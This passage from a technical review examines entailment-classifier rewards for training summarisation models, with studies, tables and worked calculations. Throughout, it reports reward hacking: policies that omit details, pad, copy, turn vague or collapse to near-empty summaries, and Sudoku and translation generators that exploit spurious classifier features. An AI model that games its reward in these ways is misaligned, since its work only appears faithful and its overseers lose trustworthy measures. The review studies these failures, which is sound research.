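The danger arises because invented claims usually count as neutral and distorted ones as contradictions. *Improving Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization Models* (Dixit, Wang and colleagues) sorts summary errors this way, as does the prompt that *MaxIM* (2026) uses to check claims in summaries.

Suppose that a policy often gets the closing month of the Marden pool wrong. With λ = 1, μ = 0 and a classifier that is certain of every label, "The pool will close in April" scores −1 and "The pool will close in March" scores 1. "The pool will close because of asbestos" scores 0, since the article doesn't mention asbestos. The policy therefore gains half as much by replacing the wrong month with an invented cause as it would by correcting the month. At λ = 9, it gains nine tenths as much.

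Penalising contradiction more than neutral also favours vague wording, because the classifier tends to assign a higher contradiction probability to a sentence with a specific detail, such as a month. Suppose it gives "The pool will close in March" 0.80 for entailment, 0.05 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction, and gives "The pool faces changes" 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. The precise sentence scores higher under any equal weights, but at λ = 2 and μ = 0 it scores 0.50 and the vague one 0.56.

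These are inferences from the formula. No published study seems to have compared versions of the same summariser trained with different weights on the neutral and contradiction labels, so nobody has measured how much invention or vagueness a contradiction-only penalty would produce.

Equal weights avoid the problem, but they bring back the plain entailment probability and its weaknesses. No choice of λ and μ noticeably lowers the reward when the classifier accepts a near-empty summary or mistakes an error for entailment, because the weights then multiply probabilities near zero. Roit and colleagues list undetected errors as a limitation of their method for the same reason.

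Best-match scoring can cancel a contradiction penalty. If an answer sentence in *Self-Correcting RAG* contradicts one piece of evidence but is unrelated to another, the unrelated piece is the better match, and the sentence scores −0.2 instead of −2.0. Under this scoring, "The council voted to keep the pool open" would score −0.2, since it contradicts the first sentence of the Marden article but is neutral towards the sentence about the residents' group. An invented opening date would get the same score. To avoid this, the reward would need to take the highest contradiction probability and the highest entailment probability over the source sentences separately.

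*Self-Correcting RAG* reports that a smaller contradiction penalty led to more hallucinated content. This is the closest to a direct test of λ, but it concerns search in question answering, where no policy is trained. Lowering λ also shrinks the gaps between rewards relative to the search's fixed bonus for exploring new answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the treatment of neutral statements. The system's faithfulness measures rely on the same kind of classifier as its reward, so they are not a held-out check.

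### Which labels help to detect errors

If neutral and contradiction carried different information about summary errors, a detector that uses all three labels should beat one that uses only entailment. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) tested this on six collections of summaries that people had marked as consistent or inconsistent. Its detector runs an entailment classifier on every pair of source sentence and summary sentence. For each summary sentence, it sorts the probabilities into 50 bins, and a small trained layer turns the bin counts into a score. The paper compares versions of this layer trained on different subsets of the labels, using three classifiers that differed in their training data. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones. Guessing gives 50%.

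| Labels available to the detector | VitaminC + MNLI | ANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 74.4 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| Neutral | 71.2 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Contradiction | 72.5 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| Entailment and contradiction | 74.0 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| All three | 74.0 | 69.7 | 73.0 |

Adding contradiction to entailment raised the scores of two of the classifiers by 1.0 and 0.4 points and lowered the best one's by 0.4 points. The layer could learn any weights, so tuning λ and μ seems to offer little gain, at least for detection.

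The result for neutral alone is weak because most source sentences have nothing to do with a given summary sentence, and most pairs are therefore neutral even when the summary is correct. When the premise is the whole source, neutral means that the statement appears nowhere in the source, so the label should be more informative. The result for contradiction may be good partly because the layer was trained on artificial errors made with edits such as negating a sentence, which produce contradictions rather than invented claims.

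These summaries also came from models that had not trained against the detector. Two sets of weights can detect errors equally well on such summaries and still change a policy in different ways, because training shifts the policy towards whatever the chosen weights penalise only lightly.

### Penalising invented entities

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) did vary the size of a penalty in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, though on entities rather than classifier labels. They wanted to remove false additions while keeping true ones. In their example, a summary refers to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" when the article has only "Mr Juncker". The added title and first name are correct and useful, but an entailment classifier should label them neutral.

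Their classifier labels each name, place, date or number using three features: the probability a language model gives it without the source, the probability another model gives it with the source, and whether it appears in the source. The researchers applied the classifier to the reference summaries in XSum and trained a summariser on those references. Each token of an entity classed as non-factual received a reward of −2 or −4. Every other token's reward was the probability the supervised model gave it, between 0 and 1. Doubling the penalty therefore increases its size relative to the other rewards, which stay the same.

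| Penalty | Entities classed as factual | DAE score | Entities absent from the source | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 33.3 | 43.2% | 45.8 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 37.3 | 37.2% | 44.6 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 40.8 | 32.8% | 43.0 |

The share of factual entities is measured by the same classifier that set the penalty, so it was bound to rise. The score also rose on DAE, a held-out checker that tests whether the grammatical relations in a summary follow from the source. The fall in ROUGE is harder to interpret, because a summary that leaves out the unsupported facts in an XSum reference will match fewer of the reference's words even if it is better.

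Strengthening the penalty from 2 to 4 lowered the share of entities that the classifier judged to be true additions from 24.0% to 22.4%, which is relevant to omission. Without a penalty, the share was 21.6%. The share of words not found in the source also fell, from 27.7% to 26.9%, a small move towards copying. Some of this loss may come from penalising factual entities by mistake, because the classifier makes many errors. In a test on labelled entities, only 71% of those it called non-factual were so, and it found 56% of the non-factual ones.

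In the terms used above, Cao and colleagues raised μ for a selected part of neutral content. They left distortions out of their experiments because they found only 55 among 2,838 entities. Their result supports the idea that penalising invention reduces it. The result provides little evidence about overoptimisation, because the training texts were fixed references and the policy could not discover wording that the classifier failed to flag.

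### Rewarding the absence of contradiction

Chen and colleagues gave neutral content full credit, which corresponds to *w* = 1. Their reward is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between an answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The task was answering open-ended questions, with no source text to summarise.

Unsupported claims became less common, although the inference that invention carries little penalty would predict more of them. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the share of claims in long answers that were unsupported by the evidence fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

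There are two likely reasons, and only the second would hold for summaries. First, web pages about a person usually state the facts that a false claim gets wrong, so they would contradict an invented birthplace. The Marden article gives no opening date, so it can't expose an invented one. Second, a single contradiction loses the entire reward, which makes every doubtful claim a risk. A summarisation reward could work the same way, but it would discourage only the claims that might contradict the source.

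In an ablation, the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing reward with the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. The policy learned to add correct but less relevant statements, and an automatic judge rated its answers lower in quality. If one of an answer's four claims is contradicted, adding four uncontradicted claims raises this reward from 0.75 to 0.875, whereas the all-or-nothing reward stays at 0. However, under a weak KL penalty, the policy exploited the all-or-nothing reward by writing very short answers.

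The gains also depend on the model and on how they are measured. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used the no-contradiction reward as a baseline for their own method. Their measure combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, so leaving things out lowers the score. Averaged over five sets of questions, the reward changed the scores of three Qwen3 models by −0.9, +0.1 and +1.0 points, and that of a Llama model by +6.6. A reward based on the share of supported claims, which gives neutral claims no credit, changed the same scores by −0.7, −0.5, +1.7 and +6.4. The results of the two rewards differed by at most 0.7 points for any model. Whether neutral claims received full credit or none seems to have made little difference here, although the rewards also differ in how they combine claims.

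### Weighting errors when training the checker

A weight changes how strongly a summariser favours one text over another. When the model being trained is the checker, which labels text it did not write, the weight instead changes how much evidence the model needs before it reports an error.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, needed to weight the incorrect labels because errors were scarce in their data. They trained a checker on answers to questions from a Chinese search engine, where annotators had labelled 86.86% of the sentences correct. A checker that always answered "correct" would therefore be right 86.86% of the time but find no errors. "Incorrect" here means that a sentence is false in the world, whether or not the supporting documents entail it.

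The checker first learned from annotated examples and then trained with GRPO. Its reward scored how well it judged whether a sentence was correct and, at half the weight, whether the documents supported it. One variant received an extra reward for spotting an incorrect sentence and an extra penalty for missing one. Only this variant improved on the starting checker on both main measures. Its F1 score for incorrect sentences, which combines the share of them it found with the share of the sentences it flagged that were incorrect, rose from 0.338 to 0.345. The rate at which it identified the worst answer to a question rose from 0.364 to 0.369. Without the extra reward, the F1 score for incorrect sentences fell during training. The gains are small, but F1 on correct sentences barely changed, from 0.9240 to 0.9237.

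Weighting the incorrect labels can change which label a checker should choose, so it doesn't just rescale the reward. Suppose a right label earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with a bonus *b* for catching an error and a penalty *b* for missing one. If a checker assigns probability *s* to a sentence being incorrect, it earns s(1 + b) on average by calling the sentence incorrect and 1 − s − sb by calling it correct. It should report an error whenever *s* is above 1/[2(1 + b)]. This cut-off falls from 0.5 at *b* = 0 to 0.25 at *b* = 1.

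A checker trained this way may work less well as a reward than as a detector. Suppose an entailment classifier is trained with a standard log-probability loss that gives "not entailed" examples *k* times the usual weight. Its ideal output changes from *p* to p/[p + k(1 − p)]. The order of the summaries stays the same, but at *k* = 3 the score of the summary with five supported details falls from 0.59 to 0.32, and the score of the one with three falls from 0.73 to 0.47. With log *p* as the reward and α = 0.1, the ideal policy's preference for the shorter summary rises from a factor of 6.7 to about 29. This calculation assumes that the anchor produces both summaries equally often, and no experiment has tested it on a summariser. A classifier tuned to miss fewer errors could therefore increase omission even if every detail it discourages is in the source.

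## Tests of the classifiers on fixed summaries

Researchers can test an entailment classifier on existing summaries before training a policy against it. People mark each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source, the classifier scores the same summaries, and the researchers measure how well its scores agree with the human labels. These tests cost little and identify classifiers that are too inaccurate to serve as a reward. They are much less useful for judging which of the accurate classifiers would be safe to optimise against.

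### Measuring agreement

Balanced accuracy requires a score threshold above which a summary counts as consistent. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the share of consistent summaries ranges from 6.6% to 90.6% across the six test collections that Laban and colleagues used. A classifier that approved every summary would have a plain accuracy of 90.6% on one collection and 6.6% on another, but a balanced accuracy of 50% on both.

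ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen consistent summary above a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so random guessing gives 50%. Correlation suits graded human judgements. *GO FIGURE* (2020), for example, tests whether a metric's score correlates with the level of inconsistency in a summary.

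How well a classifier works as a reward also depends on the spacing of its scores, which balanced accuracy and AUC don't measure. Suppose a classifier gives every consistent summary 0.51 and every inconsistent one 0.49. Its balanced accuracy and AUC are both perfect. But if the anchor assigns a consistent and an inconsistent summary the same probability, the ideal RLEF policy at α = 0.1 would generate the consistent one only 1.4 times as often as the other.

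### Early tests, 2019 to 2022

The first of these tests was also the closest to optimisation. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) reranked several machine-written summaries of the same article by entailment probability, which amounts to best-of-*n* selection with an entailment reward. The classifiers available then were not good enough for this. According to Laban and colleagues, choosing summaries this way could even increase the number of errors.

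One cause of the classifiers' poor performance was the length of the premise. In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020), a classifier trained on MultiNLI (MNLI), a large collection of sentence pairs, ranked sentence pairs reasonably well but not whole summaries of whole articles. Results improved as the premises in the training data grew longer. A second cause, according to Huang and colleagues, is that classifiers tend to treat shared wording as evidence of entailment.

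Laban and colleagues give an example of how a long premise can cause a classifier to miss an unsupported sentence. Given a whole document and a three-sentence summary, the classifier assigned entailment a probability of 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence. When the same classifier compared document and summary sentences one pair at a time, the highest scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. A reward based on the first score would have been close to its maximum despite the unsupported sentence.

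Better training data can also improve accuracy, without splitting the texts. With a classifier trained on MNLI alone, sentence-by-sentence scoring raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. After further training on VitaminC, which is built from Wikipedia revisions, the classifier reached 72.1% with or without splitting. This supports scoring the whole summary at once, as Roit and colleagues do, provided that the classifier's training data is good enough. Whole-document scoring was also faster in the team's tests, at about 6,200 documents per minute against 435, which matters when the classifier must score every summary that a policy samples.

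*TRUE* (2022) broadened the comparison to 12 metrics and 11 collections, five of them containing summaries and the rest dialogue, fact verification or paraphrases. An entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters, the same size as the one in RLEF, had an average AUC of 81.5 across all 11 collections and scored between 77.9 and 89.4 on the five with summaries. A smaller version averaged 76.8 across all 11. The best-match method of Laban and colleagues averaged 81.4, and a question-and-answer check 80.7. Averaging the three methods' scores raised the AUC to 86.0, so they make partly different mistakes.

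The researchers then read 180 examples that at least one of these three methods had misjudged. In 21, the inconsistency was subtle. One source reported that the police had questioned the French politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she "was paid for fake work", while the summary said the claims were that she "worked illegally". The question-and-answer check gave this summary a high score because most of its questions had the same answer in both texts. In 35 of the 80 examples that every method misjudged, the human label looked wrong, compared with 10 of 100 examples drawn at random. Some of a good classifier's apparent errors are therefore the annotators' errors, so small differences in performance between good classifiers mean little.

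### Where checkers stand now

Newer tests are harder. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten collections of human-labelled claims paired with the documents that should support them. Recent models wrote most of the claims. Two of the collections contain summaries from strong fine-tuned summarisers, one for CNN/Daily Mail and one for XSum. The table shows balanced accuracy with the threshold fixed at the middle of each checker's range.

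| Checker | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed, an entailment classifier (11 billion parameters) | 54.6 | 52.3 | 61.0 |
| Best-match average of Laban and colleagues | 51.1 | 61.5 | 67.9 |
| AlignScore (355 million) | 52.4 | 71.4 | 70.4 |
| MiniCheck (770 million) | 69.9 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus, prompted | 65.2 | 72.4 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 66.7 | 76.5 | 75.3 |

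The large entailment classifier is barely better than guessing on either summary collection. It comes from the *TRUE* team and resembles the classifier that did well in their tests, though it was trained on a different mixture of data. The fixed threshold may explain part of the drop in performance, but the comparison between systems changed little when the MiniCheck researchers tuned a threshold for each collection. Stronger summarisers probably also make errors that are harder to detect.

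MiniCheck's advantage comes from its training data. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim could be inferred only by combining two sentences, then wrote versions that omitted one of the two, leaving the claim unsupported. The researchers added about 14,000 of these synthetic examples to 21,000 ordinary entailment examples and merged the neutral and contradiction labels into a single "unsupported" label. Checking the 13,000 test examples cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4, so only MiniCheck would be cheap enough to use as a reward.

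Later results show a modest advance. In LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a 7-billion-parameter successor to MiniCheck ranks first, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wizwand, a website that collects published benchmark results, lists February 2025 figures for the XSum summaries in *Fact-checking on AggreFact Xsum*. GPT-4o leads with 76.4, close to GPT-4's score in the table above, and MiniCheck has 70.8. Wizwand's *Binary Fact-checking on MediaSum* lists January 2026 macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) on summaries of broadcast interviews. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 85.4, GPT-5 80.2, the specialised checker FactCG 79.1 and MiniCheck 74.3. Wizwand's figures are second-hand and best treated as approximate.

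A general-purpose model can be a worse judge than a fine-tuned checker. Gehrmann gave several language models the instructions that human annotators had followed for SEAHORSE, a multilingual collection of rated summaries, and asked whether each of 7,793 summaries was attributable to its article. The models' answers matched the human label for 70% to 74% of the summaries, and their correlation with the labels was at most 0.50. A checker fine-tuned on the same kind of data reached a correlation of 0.59. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed on 73%. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features. If so, using one as the reward and the other as the held-out checker would leave their common errors undetected.

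### Scores that follow wording and length

A classifier can agree with human labels without measuring consistency. If summaries that copy their source are usually consistent with it, a classifier that measures only copying will look accurate, and a policy trained against that classifier will learn to copy.

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) tested whether learned entailment metrics rely on copying by comparing them with two simple measures of it. Coverage is the share of a summary's words that appear in the source, and density is the typical length of the copied spans. Neither can separate a faithful summary from an unfaithful one with the same overlap. The researchers correlated each metric with human judgements, summary by summary, and with the copying measures. They concluded that the learned metrics may be relying on overlap. *Mitigating the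 Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) states the finding more strongly, saying that such metrics often correlate better with length, copying or perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to a language model) than with human scores.

The results in *TRUE* suggest how a test collection can hide the problem. *TRUE* includes a baseline that counts only the words a summary shares with its source. The table compares this baseline's AUC with that of the 11-billion-parameter entailment classifier.

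| Collection | Summaries from | Word overlap | Entailment classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | CNN/Daily Mail and XSum | 76.1 | 89.4 |
| QAGS-C | CNN/Daily Mail | 63.8 | 82.1 |
| QAGS-X | XSum | 51.1 | 83.8 |
| MNBM | XSum | 46.2 | 77.9 |

Word overlap does best on the one collection that mixes the two news sources. This is probably because XSum summaries copy less and contain more errors, so overlap helps to identify a summary's source, which by itself predicts the label. Knowing the source would be useless in training, where the policy's candidate summaries all describe the same article. Within XSum, overlap is no better than guessing, but the entailment classifier still scores about 80, so it must detect more than copying. These figures don't show how far it also relies on copying.

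The effect of length is harder to interpret. In an analysis of long scientific summaries, *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) found a correlation of −0.75 between a summary's faithfulness score and its number of tokens. Sentences later in a summary also scored lower. The paper attributes this to a real decline in quality as the summary gets longer, but a metric biased against long texts would produce the same correlation. In either case, a policy can raise its score by writing less.

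Editing the summaries gives cleaner evidence than correlation, because the experimenter knows exactly what changed. Ramprasad (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that some metrics respond more to harmless rewording than to factual corrections. Appending innocuous, content-free sentences raised the scores of most metrics. A further test split the examples by whether a simple classifier could judge them from surface features alone, and every metric did substantially worse on those the classifier could not judge. A prompted version of ChatGPT was the most robust.

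Padding raises the score partly through averaging, which Chen and colleagues' policy exploited by adding less relevant claims. In the example from Laban and colleagues, a fourth sentence that scores 0.99 would raise the average from 0.67 to 0.75 without correcting anything. If the classifier reads the summary as a whole, any increase from padding is the classifier's error. Whether a policy learns to pad or to omit will depend on how the reward combines sentences and on what the anchor model already tends to write.

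### Accurate classifiers that failed as rewards

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained models against classifiers that had scored well on held-out data and found that the outputs could still be bad. Their paper, *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, traces the failures to three causes: labelling mistakes that follow a pattern, a harmless feature that happens to accompany good examples, and outputs unlike anything in the classifier's training data. They ran an experiment for each cause on Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 numbers of a grid and must fill in the rest. Its reward is a classifier's probability that the completed grid is valid.

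**Noise-induced spurious correlation.** The researchers trained a classifier on a million grids and deliberately mislabelled 500 of them (0.05%) as valid. These 500 were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of the test grids, but it accepted all of a further 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, while the share of valid grids never reached 15%. A generator that only imitated the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right.

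**Naturally occurring spurious correlation.** Here the labels were correct, but 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a number among the last nine. The classifier could therefore reach 99.9% accuracy by checking for repeats. Early in training, the generator produced about 133,000 completions without such a repeat. Of these, 92.8% were invalid, and the invalid ones received an average reward of 0.983.

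The same thing happened in machine translation with real annotations. Experts marked errors in Chinese-to-English translations, and a classifier learned to predict whether each token was free of error. The experts had accepted 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), so ellipses earned a high reward, and more than three quarters of the translations came to contain one. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 23.1 before the translation model was trained on this reward and never exceeded 21.0 during training. In another run, the model inserted the word "conduct" where it made no sense.

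The third Sudoku experiment introduced covariate shift by training the classifier only on grids that ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number. Training against this classifier raised the reward above 0.8, although fewer than 10% of the generated grids were valid.

The real example of covariate shift is the one closest to an entailment reward. The task, AgreeSum, is to write a summary that every article in a group supports. The reward came from a classifier trained on human judgements of whether an article supports a summary, which was 79% accurate on held-out data. No summary in that data was shorter than seven tokens. After training on this reward, more than 90% of the model's summaries were at most two tokens long.

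Pang and colleagues attribute this collapse to the missing short examples, but they also concede that the articles technically entail such summaries. This suggests that AgreeSum needs a different remedy from the Sudoku experiment, where adding correctly labelled grids with other endings would repair the classifier. If short examples were added to AgreeSum, annotators who judged only support would have to accept many two-word summaries, just as a good classifier accepts the near-empty summary of the Marden article, so the incentive to write them would remain.

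As Pang and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments show that such failures can happen but do not measure how common they are. The researchers planted the Sudoku flaws, used small models, and chose the KL coefficient that gave the highest reward, which favours exploitation. The translation and AgreeSum experiments did not depend on planted flaws.

### From rare errors to common ones

A classifier's accuracy is an average over the summaries in the test collection, whereas a policy determines which summaries the classifier scores. Suppose the anchor model writes a certain kind of bad summary once in every 1,000 attempts, and the classifier wrongly gives it a probability of 0.99. On a test set drawn from the anchor, this mistake lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The RLEF formula gives the share of the ideal policy's summaries that would be of this kind, which depends on the probability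 the classifier gives to all the others.

| Probability given to the other summaries | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.24% | 0.15% |

The mistake is the same in all four cases, but its effect varies by a factor of about 200, depending on the strength of the penalty and how confidently the classifier accepts good summaries. A test on fixed summaries could measure that confidence if researchers reported the classifier's scores as well as its accuracy.

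A test on fixed summaries could not show how often the anchor produces a flaw that nobody has thought to look for, and a real policy may not stop where the formula predicts. In the first Sudoku experiment, only 0.1% of the correct completions ended in 7, but training raised the share of output with that ending to about 85%. Researchers have to train a summariser to measure how often it will reach the cases that its classifier misjudges.

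## Training experiments with a single entailment classifier

### Early experiments, 2018 to 2021

In 2018, Pasunuru and Bansal trained a small recurrent network on CNN/Daily Mail with a mixture of their reference-based, length-adjusted entailment reward and the usual supervised loss. Training changed the summaries only slightly. The average entailment probability, before the length adjustment, rose from 27.21% to 28.98%. A reward for ROUGE alone raised it to 28.23%, so more than half of the increase did not require a classifier. The policy also did not copy more, as the share of four-word sequences absent from the source rose from 8.81% to 10.26%, almost exactly as it did under the ROUGE reward.

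ROUGE-1 barely changed (39.41 to 39.53), but METEOR, an overlap measure that weights recall more than precision, rose from 18.27 to 20.15. Longer summaries would produce this pattern, and the uncapped length multiplier rewards them. Human readers judged only a version with an additional reward for salient words. They found its summary more relevant than an earlier system's in 55 of 100 cases and less relevant in 34.

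Pang, Lelkes and colleagues (2021), in *AgreeSum*, introduced the task of writing a summary that follows from every article in a group. Their reward was the sum of a small classifier's verdicts on four articles, with +1 for "entailed" and −1 for "not entailed". They used no KL penalty. They alternated supervised updates with reward updates, and trained a discriminator to tell the policy's output from human-written summaries, reducing the reward for output that did not resemble human writing. When they removed the discriminator, the summaries degenerated so badly that they left them out of the results table. They attributed this to the classifier, which does not encourage good language. In the later AgreeSum experiment by Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, the summaries collapsed to one or two tokens.

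With the discriminator in place, the reward worked, but the policy copied much more. The table compares this policy with a model that had nearly the same supervised training but no entailment reward. It also shows the effect of reranking, in which a larger classifier picks the best of 8 or 16 candidate summaries. This classifier was trained on the same annotations as the one in the reward and also produced the scores in the second column.

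| Model | Entailed by the article, classifier (%) | Entailed by the article, human readers (%) | Three-word sequences copied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 49.7 | 50.7 | 26.1 |
| Supervised, best of 8 | 53.7 | 59.3 | 26.7 |
| Entailment reward | 62.8 | 66.0 | 47.3 |
| Entailment reward, best of 8 | 68.2 | 63.3 | 46.9 |
| Entailment reward, best of 16 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 48.7 |

Reranking the supervised model's summaries raised both the classifier's score and the human score. Reranking the trained policy's summaries raised the classifier's score by up to 7.7 points, but the human score fell by two or three. Readers judged 600 pairs of articles and summaries per model, which is too few to establish a real decline. Still, the further gains in the classifier's score brought no visible improvement in the human score, as one would expect from a proxy that has already been optimised against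 once.

The copying probably began in the first supervised stage, which on its own produced a model that copied 60.4% of its three-word sequences. The second stage removed most of this copying, but the entailment reward seems to have brought part of it back.

Fabbri and colleagues trained BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder model, to summarise forum answers with their best-match reward. The entailment score rose from 48.13 to 56.68, while ROUGE-1 slipped from 33.37 to 33.05. The entailment score also rose to 51.14 with a reward for covering a wide range of meanings, and to 52.31 when the model learned, without any reward, to point to relevant source sentences. A rise of three or four points can therefore be a side effect of other changes. Two annotators rated the faithfulness of summaries for 50 questions, but they did not rate summaries from the policy trained with the entailment reward alone.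 A policy trained with rewards for entailment, ROUGE and range of meanings together scored 4.13 out of 5, against 3.72 for the baseline.

### RLEF on XSum

Roit and colleagues pushed the entailment score much further. Their anchor was an 11-billion-parameter T5, another pretrained encoder-decoder model, with supervised training on XSum. Their classifier was a T5 of the same size, trained on ANLI, a collection of entailment examples that people wrote to fool existing classifiers. They used this classifier both to provide the reward and to measure the share of summaries judged entailed, so that share is not a held-out result.

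The held-out checker was Q², a question-and-answer method. It uses its own entailment model to compare the answers, so it is not wholly independent.

Two baselines used the same classifier without reinforcement learning. One removed every training example whose reference summary the classifier rejected. The other kept all the examples but began each article with a phrase showing whether the classifier accepted its reference, and always used the "accepted" phrase at test time. The α = 0.1 policy sampled at a temperature of 1 and the α = 0.2 policy at 0.3.

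| Model | Judged entailed (%) | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Coverage (%) | Density | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 63.93 | 41.08 | 45.32 | 68.93 | 0.79 | 21.69 |
| Filtered training data | 74.54 | 43.01 | 43.84 | 69.21 | 0.81 | 20.74 |
| Control phrase | 71.64 | 43.26 | 45.19 | 69.83 | 0.82 | 20.94 |
| RLEF, α = 0.2 | 83.17 | 48.40 | 44.80 | 72.08 | 0.91 | 20.14 |
| RLEF, α = 0.1 | 94.66 | 54.84 | 41.77 | 75.03 | 0.98 | 17.72 |

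With the α = 0.1 policy, the share of summaries that the classifier labelled as not entailed fell from 36% to 5%. The true improvement must be smaller, because the classifier labels too many summaries as entailed. It accepted 60% of the reference summaries in XSum's training set, whereas Roit and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% follow from their source.

Q² is better evidence that the policies became more consistent. If the last stretch of optimisation had only exploited the classifier, Q² should have levelled off or fallen. It rose by 0.38 points for each point gained in the classifier's score between the anchor and the α = 0.2 policy, and by 0.56 between the α = 0.2 and α = 0.1 policies, so neither policy had passed its peak on this measure. However, Q² checks only what a summary states, so, like the classifier, it cannot detect a loss of informativeness.

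ROUGE-1, which could in principle reflect such a loss, fell by 3.55 points. But as with Cao and colleagues' penalty, some of that drop may be because the summaries left out the unsupported facts in XSum's references.

### Which words disappeared

Multiplying length by coverage gives a rough count of the words each model takes from the source. The anchor's average summary has about 15.0 tokens that appear in the article and 6.7 that do not. For the α = 0.1 policy, the figures are 13.3 and 4.4. Roit and colleagues take the higher coverage to mean that the policies use more terms from the document. By this count, the policies use fewer, and coverage rises because the number of words from outside the article falls by more.

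The count also suggests that the policy first drops content the source lacks and, under harder optimisation, starts to drop content the source supports as well. The α = 0.2 policy's summaries are 1.6 tokens shorter than the anchor's, and about 70% of the loss consists of words that are not in the article. The α = 0.1 policy's summaries are another 2.4 tokens shorter, but only half of that further loss consists of such words. These figures are only indicative, because a word in the article can still be part of a false statement and a word from outside it can be a fair paraphrase.

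The summaries rarely contained whole copied phrases. Density divided by coverage, which is the average length of the copied run that a copied word belongs to, rose from about 1.15 words to 1.31. In AgreeSum, however, the share of six-word sequences taken from the articles rose from 4.0% to 26.1%. The KL penalty is one plausible reason that phrase copying stayed rare here, because it penalises a policy for copying phrases that its anchor would not have copied, and an anchor trained on XSum copies little.

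There was far less room for improvement on TL;DR, the collection of Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues used, because the classifier already accepted 94.11% of the supervised model's summaries. RLEF with α = 0.1 raised the share to 99.39%. Q² rose from 74.34 to 77.55, length fell from 27.69 tokens to 26.57, and ROUGE-1 hardly changed. Summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' own policy, which was trained on human preferences, averaged 37.12 tokens, and the classifier accepted 94.56% of them. The entailment reward therefore shortened summaries, while the human-preference reward lengthened them. When Roit and colleagues applied their Reddit-trained policy to CNN/Daily Mail articles without further training, the share accepted by the classifier again rose, from 92.53% to 95.00%, Q² rose from 69.52 to 71.08, and summaries became two tokens shorter.

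### Varying the penalty and the temperature

To choose their settings, Roit and colleagues trained 24 policies on XSum, one for each combination of eight values of α (from 0.1 to 0.8) and three sampling temperatures (0.1, 0.3 and 1). The range of α is wide, since the formula for the ideal policy raises the probability of a summary with *p* = 0.9 relative to one with *p* = 0.5 by a factor of 198 at α = 0.1, but only 1.16 at α = 0.8.

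Lowering α raised coverage and the share of summaries judged entailed, but it also lowered ROUGE-1 and shortened the summaries. Roit and colleagues attribute the shorter summaries to the policy learning to avoid inconsistencies by mentioning fewer details. Raising the temperature also raised the entailed share, lowered ROUGE-1 and shortened the summaries. They conjecture that a higher temperature produces more varied summaries during training, which takes the policy further from the wording of the references.

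α and temperature had opposite effects on coverage. At a given α, policies with a lower temperature used a larger share of words from the article, but the classifier accepted fewer of their summaries. Reusing the article's vocabulary was evidently not enough for the classifier to accept a summary, which is evidence against copying as the main source of the gains.

The sweep is the closest thing to an overoptimisation curve for an entailment reward, but Roit and colleagues plotted the classifier's verdicts for the 24 policies only against ROUGE-1, length and coverage. Plotting Q² or human ratings as well would have shown whether quality peaked within the range. The sweep also stops at α = 0.1, where the entailed share was still rising, so the effect of a weaker penalty is unknown.

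*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) includes a simplified version of the missing measurement. It trains a small T5 model on XSum with a reward for length alone, then uses a prompted language model to compare the results with the supervised summaries. Weakening the penalty increased the reward but preserved less of the quality. Because length has almost no connection with quality, quality could peak much later under an entailment reward.

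### The collapse of the smallest policy

Roit and colleagues also trained policies with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters, using the same settings. All three raised the entailed share well above the supervised model's. The two larger policies changed the length of their summaries only slightly, but the smallest cut its summaries to half the length of the references.

Roit and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that a larger policy generalises better and can score well with the classifier while keeping the KL penalty low, whereas a small one cannot do both and so writes shorter summaries, which is easier. The second is that the anchor grows with the policy, because both start from the same model, and a larger anchor may give lower probabilities to uninformative or copied summaries, which would increase the penalty for producing them.

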